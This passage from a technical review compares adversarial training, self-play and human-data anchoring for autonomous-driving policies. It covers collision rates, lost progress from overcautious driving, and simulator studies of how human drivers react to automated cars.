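| Object-based | KING attacks | 6.2% | 0.0% | 500 | 0.12 |
| Object-based | Teacher's attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 482 | 0.18 |
| Object-free | Ordinary traffic | 52.3% | 0.0% | 460 | 0.36 |
| Object-free | KING attacks | 50.9% | 0.0% | 467 | 0.32 |
| Object-free | Teacher's attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 300 | 1.02 |
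| Object-free | The dangerous test scenes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 297 | 1.08 |

Progress is the distance driven, presumably in meters, and acceleration is an average of its forward and sideways components. After training on the teacher's attacks, both systems had perfect collision results, so counting only collisions would hide the differences between them. The object-based system's progress in ordinary driving was almost unchanged. The object-free system drove 35 percent less far than it did after training on ordinary traffic, and its acceleration nearly tripled, both of which passengers and the driver behind would notice.

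The teacher probably did not cause the slowdown, because the object-free system slowed down just as much when the researchers trained it on the dangerous test scenes themselves. Training on KING's attacks preserved the system's progress in ordinary driving, but it still collided in half of the dangerous scenes. None of the training sets gave this system both safety in emergencies and normal progress.

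The difference may come from how well each system can distinguish dangerous traffic from harmless traffic. A system that tracks a particular car and predicts its path can brake for a cut-in and ignore a car that stays in its lane, while a system that has only occupancy probabilities may have to keep its distance from everything. In each planner, training adjusts only the weights of a fixed list of costs, such as overlap with other traffic, lost progress and jerk. If those costs do not separate danger from normal traffic, the easiest way to avoid a collision is to drive more cautiously everywhere.

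The training data may also explain the lost progress. As the paper describes the procedure, every training scenario includes an attack on the ego vehicle, and the system never trains on unmodified traffic. Mixing in ordinary scenes might restore some of the progress, and this would be easy to test.

### Later studies with both tests

Mei and colleagues repeated the comparison between solvable and unrestricted attacks in 2026 and found much smaller differences. Policies trained only on recordings crashed in 40.3 percent of generated attacks. The rate was 35.8 percent after training with an unrestricted adversary and 33.3 percent when the adversary favored solvable scenes. Route completion on ordinary recordings rose in the same order, from 73.7 to 75.7 and then 77.8 percent. Crashes on ordinary recordings also fell, but the difference between the two adversaries was smaller than the variation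 between runs.

Their adversary had less room for improvement than Waabi's. According to their rule-based expert, 96 percent of the unrestricted candidate paths were already solvable, and fine-tuning raised this to 99.9 percent. Attacks chosen for their danger may be unsolvable more often than candidates in general, but the change was probably still small. The policies also drove poorly, so this study provides little evidence about how a good policy would respond to unsolvable attacks.

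How training selects scenes may matter as much as what the scenes contain. In one variant, Mei and colleagues favored scenes with high fixed scores for complexity and risk. Route completion on ordinary recordings was 74.5 percent, compared with 77.8 percent under random selection, and the crash rate did not change, which suggests a small loss of everyday ability. In their full method, a separate model predicts which scenes the current policy will fail, and training favors those. Scenes therefore lose priority once the policy can handle them, which does not happen with fixed scores. The full method produced the best results in both tests, with crash rates of 11.8 percent in ordinary traffic and 31.4 percent under attack.

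*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* compares how CAT-trained and SAGE-trained policies drove on ordinary recordings. The CAT-trained policy drove 22 percent more slowly than the SAGE-trained policy, with higher jerk, and completed 67 percent of the route, compared with 77 percent. Its crash rate was only 2 points worse, less than the reported spread of 5 points, so crash figures alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

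*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, applies a stricter test of solvability to camera-based planners. For each attack, a program searches for a path that stays at least 4 meters from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. The program discarded the 15 percent of attacks for which no such path existed. For the rest, the planner imitates the escape path instead of finding one by trial and error.

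The researchers fine-tuned each planner on 50 of these scenes mixed with ordinary recordings. In simulated dangerous scenes, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. The paper reports that normal driving was largely preserved, but its evidence comes from fixed camera recordings, where unnecessary braking delays no one. The result therefore does not rule out a slowdown like that of Waabi's object-free system.

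The paper also gives a reason to expect less general caution in these planners. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of its collisions, so it usually failed to respond to a danger it had detected. Training can therefore teach the planner to respond to something it already recognizes. Much of that response seems specific to one planner, since DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points with attacks aimed at it and by only 6.7 points with attacks designed for SparseDrive.

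Developers also see the trade-off in practice. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, calls it the "seesaw problem" because training fixes one failure and another appears later. Liu's group trains on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are known to be solvable because the vehicle got through each one, and in simulation they are a thousand times more common than crashes. Tests at Mcity showed a 90 percent improvement in safety performance, but the university gives no separate figure for ordinary driving.

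### Weighing attacks during planning

A planner can also consider hostile behavior without any adversarial training. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, took an existing rule-based planner that generates several possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest cost. They added a model that predicts how other road users will move. For each path, the model makes two normal predictions and eight in which it steers someone toward a collision with the ego vehicle. The planner then minimizes the average cost,

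$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[c]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{adversarial}}[c],\qquad w=0.8$$

where $c$ is the cost of a path given what the others do.

One of their tests penalizes excessive caution directly. A pedestrian steps into the road, either running or walking slowly. The ego vehicle has to slow for the runner, but it should speed up slightly and pass ahead of the slow walker. If it slows for the walker, they are likely to meet in its lane.

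A planner that used the average of normal predictions scored 59 out of 100 with the runner and 100 with the walker. One that judged each path by its worst normal prediction scored 92 and 49. The mixed planner scored 74 and 100, so it avoided the worst-case planner's failures with the slow walker but achieved less than half of that planner's improvement over the average-based planner with the runner.

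Having some normal predictions mattered more than the exact share of adversarial ones. The average score over both pedestrians was 80 without adversarial predictions, 87 when they made up 60 or 80 percent, and 62 when all predictions were adversarial. A likely reason is that the model generates each attack against the path the planner is considering. If an imagined pedestrian hits the car whether it slows down or continues, the attacks add about the same penalty to both options. The planner then has to choose between them using the normal predictions, and without those it has little basis for choosing.

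This supports mixing hostile and ordinary behavior only at the planning stage, and a policy trained on a similar mixture might respond differently. Zhao and Soatto report no score for the mixed planner in ordinary traffic. They left out the standard nuPlan test because every planner they compared with theirs scored between 91 and 92 percent, including the worst-case planner that did badly with the slow walker. Either the worst-case planner's caution rarely matters in everyday traffic, or the standard score is too insensitive to show its effect.

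## Whether trained policies fit human driving conventions

A policy can avoid crashes and still be hard to share a road with, for instance if it pulls out when people expect it to wait. To look for such mismatches, researchers train policies only with one another, then place one among recorded human drivers in a log replay. If the policy crashes far more often there than among copies of itself, it has probably learned habits that work only because its copies share them.

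The main studies of this kind use self-play without an adversary, so they can show how policies that learn together miss human conventions, but not the added effect of hostile traffic. The two kinds of training may also fail differently. In the side-choosing game, an adversary pushes the policy toward picking a side at random, whereas copies of a policy trained by self-play would agree on a side, which could as easily be the left as the right.

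### Rules that only the copies share

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to use it. They then built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never crashed, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the scenes, even though the side road had a line where drivers must give way.

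Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so the copies of the policy had evidently found another way to settle who goes first. The reward contains no penalty for ignoring the line, so any rule that both cars follow works equally well. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait and would keep going. The policy might notice this in time and brake, but testing it against copies of itself cannot show whether it would.

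The policy also behaved unusually at crosswalks. When a pedestrian stood waiting, it stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it passed behind them in 71 percent of cases, stopped in 14 percent, and drove across in front of them in 15 percent. A crash rate would not reflect any of this behavior unless the car hit someone.

### The drop from copies to replayed people

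Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, measured the effect by training policies on 200 recorded WOMD scenes and testing them on 10,000 others. In one test, copies of the policy drove every vehicle. In the other, the policy drove one randomly chosen vehicle in log replay. The only reward was for reaching the destination, and a vehicle that crashed was removed from the scene.

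They also trained a version with a human anchor, a second policy that imitates recorded drivers and toward which training pulls the first. Their anchor learned from 30 minutes of driving. Self-play then minimized

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of the learning algorithm PPO, $\pi$ is the driving policy and $\tau$ is the anchor. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.06 in the version they examined most closely. The KL divergence becomes large when the policy almost never does something that the anchor often does. Suppose the anchor yields 70 percent of the time at a certain junction. A policy that yields half the time has a divergence of 0.08 there, while one that yields 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 2.6. The real calculation compares probabilities of small changes in steering and acceleration,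 so nobody has to define what yielding is.

| Training | Among copies: collisions | Among replayed people: collisions | Among replayed people: goal reached | Among replayed people: off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% | 9.3% |
| Replayed traffic | 13.2% | 19.5% | 71.7% | 10.3% |
| Replayed traffic with anchor | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% | 11.9% |
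| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% | 19.1% |

Without an anchor, the self-play policy's collision rate tripled, rising 18 points, when it drove among replayed human drivers instead of copies of itself. With the anchor, the rate rose 8 points. The increase was concentrated where paths crossed. More than 70 percent of the recorded paths cross no other vehicle's path. On the paths in the training scenes that do cross another, the unanchored policy collided 40 to 65 percent of the time, while the anchored policy's collision rate stayed within about 8 points of its rate among copies.

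The table is less favorable to self-play than the paper suggests. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that self-play was more effective than training in replayed traffic under all test conditions. Without an anchor, the self-play policy collided more and reached fewer goals among replayed people than the policy trained in replayed traffic. With an anchor, it reached more goals (76.3 percent against 72.7) but also collided more (14.7 percent against 11.4).

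The anchor also lowered the collision rate of the policy trained in replayed traffic, from 19.5 to 11.4 percent. That policy had no copies of itself to form private conventions with, so part of the anchor's benefit must come from something other than preventing such conventions. In the 50 scenes the researchers watched, anchored policies kept more distance from other vehicles. Leaving a larger gap is partly a convention, but it would also prevent collisions with drivers who follow no convention.

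The policy trained only by imitation drove poorly, and its collision rate hardly changed between the two tests. Replayed traffic therefore mainly raises the collision rate of policies that put the car somewhere the recorded driver was not.

### Thirty minutes of human data at a larger scale

Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the idea with far more simulation in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), calling the method spiced self-play. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, in up to 50,000 WOMD scenes. It gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The KL penalty had the same form as before, with a weight of 0.075.

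The smallest useful anchor learned from 30 minutes of human driving, split into 200 recordings of nine seconds each. It drove poorly, reaching its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 percent of replayed test scenes. The researchers tested the finished policies on 10,000 unseen scenes, with one policy driving the car that had made the recording.

| Human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off road | Clean arrival |
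|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

A collision counts as at-fault here if the other vehicle was ahead and the ego vehicle was moving toward it. Thirty minutes of human data cut these collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of SMART, a model trained on the full Waymo training set to imitate traffic (the last row). But the policy also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. A designer would usually accept this tradeoff because hitting a person is worse than crossing a road edge, but a single success score would not show it.

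The collisions that remained were also milder, based on estimates of how much each impact changed the ego vehicle's velocity. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when that change exceeds 15 miles per hour. This happened in 23.3 percent of at-fault collisions without human data and 2.0 percent with an anchor, or roughly 50 crashes compared with one.

Slower driving probably explains much of this. The unanchored policy finished its episodes in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, and the anchored one in 64 steps (6.4 seconds). The destination was the recorded driver's position after nine seconds, so even the anchored policy was probably faster than most people. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted reward for arriving after 64 steps is about 23 percent lower than for arriving after 38. The anchor therefore made the policy drive at a more human pace for less reward, whereas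 in the side-choosing game it would only select between equally good ways of driving.

An anchor might also speed up policies that adversarial training has made too slow, as CAT sometimes did, but the spiced self-play experiments did not test this.

The policy's motion also became more human-like by a standard realism score, which compares features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other road users with recorded driving. The score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not rise further with more. SMART scored 0.755 although it drove worse, so a high realism score does not guarantee competent driving. The adversaries that Stoler and colleagues tested, by contrast, hardly changed how human-like their policies' acceleration and turning were.

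### Harder scenes and traffic that reacts

Most WOMD scenes require little coordination, so Cornelisse and colleagues also picked the 200 in which the ego vehicle's recorded path crossed the most other paths. In these scenes the at-fault rate was 4.9 percent without human data, 2.6 percent with 30 minutes and 2.8 percent with three hours. Thirty minutes of data thus reduced the rate less than twofold, rather than threefold as before, and SMART's rate was about the same as the anchored policies', at 2.7 percent. The paper nevertheless says that the anchored policies kept the same margins over their competitors. SMART still arrived cleanly in only 43 percent of the scenes, compared with about 93 percent for the anchored policies.

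The anchor helped less when the other cars could react. In the same 200 scenes with IDM traffic, the at-fault rate fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent with 30 minutes of data, but only to 3.6 percent with three hours. The share of clean arrivals was 89 percent with either anchor and without one. IDM cars do not follow human conventions very closely, so these results may underestimate the benefit among real drivers. The smaller improvement may also mean that part of the gain in replayed traffic comes from leaving more room for cars that never brake.

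The choice of which collisions to count matters just as much. Without an anchor, the rate of all collisions was 1.7 points higher when the policy drove among replayed people than among copies of itself. With an anchor based on 30 minutes of data, it was 1.8 points higher, so the anchor did not reduce the performance drop by this measure. For at-fault collisions, the paper reports a performance drop of about 1.5 points without an anchor and about 0.2 with one.

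The difference comes from collisions that the rule does not blame on the ego vehicle. With 30 minutes of human data, these went from 0.6 to 1.3 percent of scenes. Some are probably the false rear-end crashes that log replay produces. Others could reflect driving that surprises people, but replay cannot distinguish the two.

### Why the two studies cannot be read as a trend

Among replayed human drivers, the policy trained without human data collided in 27.3 percent of cases in the 2024 study and 2.7 percent in the 2026 study. Anchoring to human data therefore cannot explain the improvement. The later study used a different simulator, PufferDrive instead of Nocturne. Its policy also drove the car that made the recording, whose path was measured more accurately than those of the cars around it, while the earlier policy drove a random vehicle.

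The number of training scenes probably matters most. The 2024 policies trained on 200 scenes and the later ones on up to 50,000. In the set of 200 hard scenes, an unanchored policy trained on 100 scenes caused a collision 29.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for one trained on 50,000. Training on more roads and starting positions helped far more than the anchor did, and it required no examples of human driving.

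Relative effects are easier to compare between the two studies than collision rates, provided they cover the same type of collision. With 30 minutes of human data, the anchor reduced total collisions in replay by 46 percent in the first study and by 26 percent in the second. The second study's two-thirds reduction in at-fault collisions can't be compared with the first study, which did not assign fault.

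The second study is therefore better evidence that a competent driving policy can benefit from a little human data, while the first shows a larger mismatch in policies that had not yet learned to drive well. The studies are not independent, since Cornelisse and Vinitsky wrote the first and helped write the second.

### Human conventions or just unfamiliar drivers

A policy might do badly among replayed human drivers because it does not know their conventions, because those drivers do not react to it, or because it copes badly with any driver unlike itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, provide a way to separate these causes by testing one self-play policy in the same scenes with several kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it is scored out of 100 for comfort and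 lane keeping.

| Other vehicles | 1,000 interactive scenes | 1,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| SMART | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Replayed people | 38.8 | 53.1 |

In the interactive scenes, the policy scored 21 points lower when the other cars replayed recorded human driving than when copies of the policy drove them. The drop was 11 points when the other cars were driven by SMART, a model that imitates people but can react. About half of the drop therefore appears even when human-like traffic responds to the ego vehicle. The other half may arise because replayed cars don't react, though SMART's errors in imitating people could also contribute.

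IDM traffic, which drives much less like people than SMART does, caused a drop of 13 points. The policy seems to have trouble with unfamiliar drivers in general, not just with human conventions. Over 100 billion steps of training, at-fault collisions stayed close to zero among copies of the policy but remained about ten times as frequent in IDM traffic, with no steady improvement.

An experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues shows that a policy can pass the replay test without learning to coordinate. Policies that trained directly among replayed people caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any of the anchored self-play policies. Their collision rate was 0.8 to 1.2 percent when they drove among copies of themselves. They had learned to handle cars that never give way, but the copies either all waited for another car to adjust or all failed to adjust.

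The same caution would apply to a replay test of CAT or ADV-0, whose hostile cars never give way either. A small drop in performance among replayed human drivers would not mean that those policies can recognize when a human driver is offering to let them in.

### Other ways to bring in human behavior

GIGAFLOW, a large self-play system, uses no human driving data. Its reward has nine tuned terms whose weights vary between cars, so the policy encounters cautious and reckless versions of itself. Sisask and colleagues report its results on WOMD scenes in which IDM controlled the other vehicles. GIGAFLOW collided in 0.43 percent of them, compared with 0.61 percent for the recorded human path. On average, it was 5.9 meters from the recorded driver's position at the same moment. This is a strong safety result, but the test did not place the policy among replayed human drivers, and it gives little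 evidence about whether people would find its driving familiar.

*SPACeR* (2025) takes the opposite approach and anchors self-play to a large model of recorded traffic, using the model to reward the policy for human-like driving. It reports results competitive with the best imitation policies. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that the pedestrians and cyclists in its training scenes followed recorded human paths, so some of the human-like behavior could have come from sharing the road with them rather than from the anchor.

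The timing of the anchor may also matter. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had already completed 100 billion steps of self-play and trained it for another billion with a penalty modeled on spiced self-play. Its score among replayed people barely changed, staying at 55.7 in interactive scenes and going from 62.8 to 62.7 in random ones. In the spiced experiments, the anchor was present from the first step, so the policy could not develop other habits before the anchor was applied.

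A less discouraging explanation is that reducing collisions would have little effect on the score, because the starting policy's main problem was hesitation. In interactive scenes, averaged over all kinds of traffic, it ran out of time in 23.1 percent of runs and caused a collision in only 3.8 percent. The anchor did raise the score in some other traffic, from 62.6 to 69.3 among IDM cars in random scenes, so it had changed how the policy drove.

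Practice at being more assertive did reduce hesitation. Wei and colleagues returned the policy to a point before each failure, let it try again in driving styles from cautious to aggressive, and trained it on the attempts that succeeded without causing new crashes for others. This resolved 46 percent of the timeouts in interactive scenes, compared with 5 percent for further ordinary self-play. The policy's score in those scenes among replayed people rose to 63.5. Overcaution can evidently arise without any adversary, and human data may not be the best way to reduce it.

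### Conventions that change at the border

A human anchor reflects the driving habits of the place where its data was recorded. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy reached its destination in 42 percent of the test scenes.

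The NOMAD method then trained the policy by self-play on a map of Singapore, using information such as speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. A KL penalty kept the trained policy close to the Boston policy. The success rate rose to over 90 percent, and the realism score, measured against recorded driving in Singapore, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

An anchor from the wrong city was thus still useful, and it did not stop the policy from switching to the other side of the road. The policy could switch because the map shows the direction of every lane and the simulated cars started in the correct lanes, so it did not have to learn the convention from other drivers. Habits that no map records, such as how long to wait before taking a gap in a merge, would be harder to correct this way, and a success rate based on reaching the goal does not measure them.

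### An adversary and an anchor together

Cornelisse and colleagues list adversarial fine-tuning of their anchored policies as a possible next step. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested a related combination in *World Models as Adversaries*, using an existing planner, Plan-R1, and a traffic model learned from driving logs. They trained the traffic model to attack the planner with one or two cars at a time, then froze the traffic model and fine-tuned the planner against it. This was one round of adversarial training rather than continuing co-training.

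During fine-tuning, a KL penalty kept the planner close to the original Plan-R1 in ordinary traffic, and a second penalty applied if its performance there fell. No separate policy was fitted to human data to serve as the reference. On nuPlan's replayed recordings, the planner's score rose by 2.60 points in hard scenes and by 0.01 in random ones.

Without the two penalties, the fine-tuned planner scored about the same in hard replayed scenes, at 80.2 compared with 80.1. In random scenes with reactive traffic, its score fell from 90.7 to 88.6, below the original planner's 90.0, and it also lost points for collisions and short times to collision. Adversarial training alone therefore made everyday driving somewhat worse, and the penalties prevented this while barely changing the score in hard scenes.

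Another of the paper's tests suggests that the planner remained somewhat cautious even with the anchor. In hard scenes where the learned traffic model drove normally, fine-tuning raised the planner's collision score from 89.2 to 93.4 but lowered its progress score from 87.9 to 83.6 and its comfort score from 99.3 to 95.2. The overall score still improved by almost 2 points.

None of these scores records who yielded or whether another driver had to brake. A more direct test would be to train four policies, one for each combination of with or without an adversary and with or without a human anchor, and compare their choices at junctions and merges with those of the recorded drivers. Running each policy with copies of itself, with replayed human drivers and with a reactive model such as SMART would help show whether any difference comes from conventions or only from keeping a greater distance.

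## Tests with live drivers and evidence from public roads

No published study appears to have put an adversarially trained driving policy among live human drivers in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether other people can predict and cope with how such a policy drives. The closest studies either test adversarially trained policies on physical vehicles with no human drivers around them, or put people near automated cars trained in other ways.

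### Physical vehicles without human drivers

In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained policies on 1:25-scale cars. Two groups of cars met at a roundabout, one from the north and one from the west. The policy controlled the first car in each group, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the rest. In training, the adversary slightly altered what the policy observed, the actions it chose, or both, rather than controlling a hostile car.

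| What the adversary altered in training | Mean travel time | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned policy, all cars on IDM | 23.6 s | 47 | 0 |
| Observations and actions | 22.1 s | 29 | 0 |
| Actions only | 22.1 s | 23 | 0 |
| Observations only | 21.4 s | 26 | 10 |

The policies learned to slow the western group so that the northern group could enter without stopping. Policies trained with random noise slowed it too much and delayed everyone, so here adversarial training produced less caution than random noise did. But the fastest policy was also the only one that crashed, which travel times would not show. IDM cars slow down whenever traffic ahead does, while a person might overtake or close the gap.

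Full-size cars have also driven in adversarial traffic, but only when that traffic was simulated. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes real automated cars driving on test tracks among virtual vehicles that AI had trained to create dangerous situations more often.

### People who correct a policy during training

Some studies involve people as supervisors. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students watched a policy's predicted path on a screen and took over when it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), people corrected a real vehicle as it learned. Takeovers rose temporarily when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appeared. After 80,000 training steps, the vehicle completed its route without help.

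A supervisor's takeovers show what the person in charge of the vehicle will accept, but not what happens to the driver behind, and a nervous supervisor could teach a policy to brake too often. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* gives a small example with an indoor robot. When another robot cut across its path, the expert controller usually stopped abruptly. After further training, the robot found a way to pass behind the other robot and avoided some of those stops.

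### How drivers respond to yielding and non-yielding cars

The clearest evidence that an automated car's driving style changes what human drivers do comes from a virtual-reality simulator. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analyzed data from 50 licensed drivers in New York City. Each driver approached a four-way intersection with yield signs while an automated car matched their speed, so that both arrived at about the same time.

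The automated car behaved in one of three ways. The yielding car always gave way, and the non-yielding car never did. The responsive car decided when to cross using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

The researchers summarized people's reactions with response maps, which predict a driver's acceleration $u$ from the recent positions of both cars:

$$u=w_h^{\top}x_h+w_a^{\top}x_a+b$$

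Here $x_h$ and $x_a$ hold three seconds of positions for the human's car and the automated car, ending half a second earlier to allow for reaction time. The researchers fitted the weights $w_h$ and $w_a$ and the constant $b$ by least squares, separately for each combination of scenario, car behavior and crossing order that had enough trials.

In one scenario where the human had the right of way but the automated car went first, drivers braked when a yielding or responsive car was close. They accelerated with the non-yielding car because it cleared the intersection quickly. In another scenario, nobody clearly had the right of way. When the yielding car went first, drivers typically started to accelerate, braked and waited, then accelerated again. They gave way to the other two cars from the start.

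The maps are rough. All 31 had a mean squared error below 1, but acceleration runs from −1 to 1 on the study's scale, so always predicting zero would do about as well by that standard. The study's trial counts are easier to interpret, and give the following shares of encounters in which the human crossed first.

| Automated car | Car had right of way | Human had right of way | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
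| Yielding | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Responsive | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Non-yielding | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Each figure rests on 49 to 75 encounters. Having the right of way raised the human's share by 24 points with the responsive car but by only 9 with the yielding car, which suggests that a car that always gives way makes the right-of-way rule a less useful guide. People also let the yielding car go first in 14 of the 75 encounters where they had the right of way and the car was prepared to wait. If adversarial training makes a policy wait more often, its encounters with people may resemble these.

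The share of live drivers who went first ranged from about 5 to 76 percent, depending on how the automated car behaved. Log replay could not have produced these results because replayed drivers do not react, so it can get the order of crossing wrong when a policy's driving style differs from the recorded driver's.

### What two human drivers do

Human drivers also hesitate around one another, so researchers need a human baseline before they can attribute hesitation to a policy. For *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator to record 85 pairs of drivers, 42 in Israel and 43 in New York. They analyzed a scene with no automated car, in which two cars approached an unsigned intersection from opposite sides and both turned left.

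The driver who arrived first nearly always went first. On the approach, New York drivers tended to speed up when the other car was farther away, while Israeli drivers tended to slow down. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. In both places, some drivers accelerated haltingly as they crossed, which the researchers attribute to hesitation.

Data like these can show how long two people take to settle who goes first, how hard they brake, and how much both vary from place to place. A policy that slows on the approach might seem normal in Israel but odd in New York. However, the analysis covers only one maneuver and only about half of the pairs, because many did not interact closely or did not make the turn as instructed.

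### An unannounced automated car

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) came closer to the test that adversarially trained policies need. Twenty drivers, in pairs, practiced merging onto a highway in virtual reality and then drove 40 trials each. The researchers told them they would meet only each other, but in half of the trials the other car was controlled by a planner that predicts how people will respond to it. This planner had no adversarial training.

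The paper reports 3 collisions in 400 trials with a human partner and 11 in 400 with the planner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each merge between humans involved two participants, so there were probably only 200 such merges, which would make the collision rates 1.5 percent with a human partner and 2.75 percent with the planner. Who went first differed significantly between the two conditions only when the participant was on the ramp.

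On these outcomes alone, the planner merged about as well as a person. But participants looked significantly longer at its car than at a human-driven one, and reported feeling safe less often when the merge ended. They answered with buttons on the steering wheel, so the researchers did not have to rely on memory.

Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of different colors drove differently, and several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. Seven of the 13 said they became more cautious around the automated cars, while five acted first, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. A policy that confuses people may therefore make some drivers hesitate and others take risks, and an average over all drivers could hide both effects.

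Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, and the simulator had no mirrors. The colors made the automated cars easier to recognize than they would be in traffic if they looked like other cars. The study still shows that a test with 20 people can reveal differences that collision counts miss.

### Tools for meeting a policy in real time

*CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) offers a cheaper way to put people and planners on the same simulated road. A person drives with a keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals, and the program sends the car's position to the planner about ten times a second. The program records the position, speed and heading of every vehicle, which researchers could use to calculate gaps, delay and hard braking. It does not measure trust or where the driver looks.

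Two planners, neither adversarially trained, have been tested with a human-driven car in this setup. In each test, the person cut in front of the automated car and stopped. An IDM planner braked to a halt behind the person's car, while a planner that tries out many short paths changed lanes. These were single demonstrations without a participant study, so they don't show which response other drivers would prefer.

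If the planner computes slowly, simulated time falls behind real time and the driver's controls lag. The framework reduces this lag through synchronization. In Bi and Wang's test, the largest accumulated timing error was 0.09 seconds with synchronization and 2.0 seconds without it. A two-second lag would be too long to support any judgment about a policy's braking.

In *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (2020), a person drove the target car in a simulator while an adversary reacted to their choices and provoked near-collisions. Such a test would show whether an attentive driver can escape an attack, which would check solvability more directly than using a rule-based expert that knows the attacker's path.

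### What public roads can show

Broaddus and colleagues report that Waymo's robotaxi service makes 400,000 trips a week in the United States. They also cite a 2023 video analysis by Brown and colleagues, which documented automated cars failing to yield when they should and failing to proceed when someone yielded to them. Pessimists expect the second failure from a policy trained among cars that close gaps on purpose. However, Scarì and colleagues point out that studies of this kind examine individual incidents and do not allow systematic evaluation. Even if only one trip in 10,000 involved a failure, 400,000 trips a week would produce 40 incidents that could be filmed.

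Crash reports would be the natural place to look for harm from cautious or unexpected braking, especially reports of human drivers hitting automated cars from behind. A count of such crashes is hard to interpret by itself because it includes cars that were waiting at a red light as well as cars that braked unnecessarily. To separate them, an operator would have to publish what the car was doing in the seconds before each impact and why. Researchers would also need to compare the crash rate per mile with that of human-driven cars on the same streets, including the minor bumps that people seldom report.

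Even a complete crash record would miss most of the effect on other drivers. If one forced stop in 1,000 ends in a collision, the other 999 produce no crash report. A low rear-end crash rate could mean that the automated car brakes predictably, or that the drivers behind it have learned to keep their distance.

No one can attribute a fleet's results, good or bad, to adversarial training unless the operator documents that it trained the deployed policy that way. Even then, operators change sensors, maps, software and service areas over the same period, so isolating the effect would require comparing two versions of the policy on the same routes.

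### The missing experiment

A decisive test would take one policy that already drives competently and train it further in two ways. One version would train against an adaptive adversary. The other would train on randomly varied traffic, with the same reward and for the same number of steps, so that variety or extra practice could not explain a difference between the two. Because training runs differ by chance, researchers should train at least five policies of each kind and divide the human drivers among them.

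The drivers would sit in a linked simulator like the one in Delft, but with mirrors and with all cars looking alike. Researchers would tell them that some cars might be automated, but not which ones or what the study compares. Each person would complete two sessions on different days, one with each kind of policy, in random order. The policies would be kept in separate sessions because people adapt to the cars around them, and mixing the two would make any difference in trust harder to detect. Some encounters in each session would be with another participant, to provide a human baseline.

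Most encounters would be ordinary: merging, crossing at a yield sign, following the ego vehicle through town, or slowing down to let it in. In the rare encounters, a third car would cut in front of the ego vehicle while the participant followed the ego vehicle. This would test whether the policy escapes the danger and whether doing so endangers someone else. These encounters should come at the end of each session so they don't make participants wary during ordinary driving.

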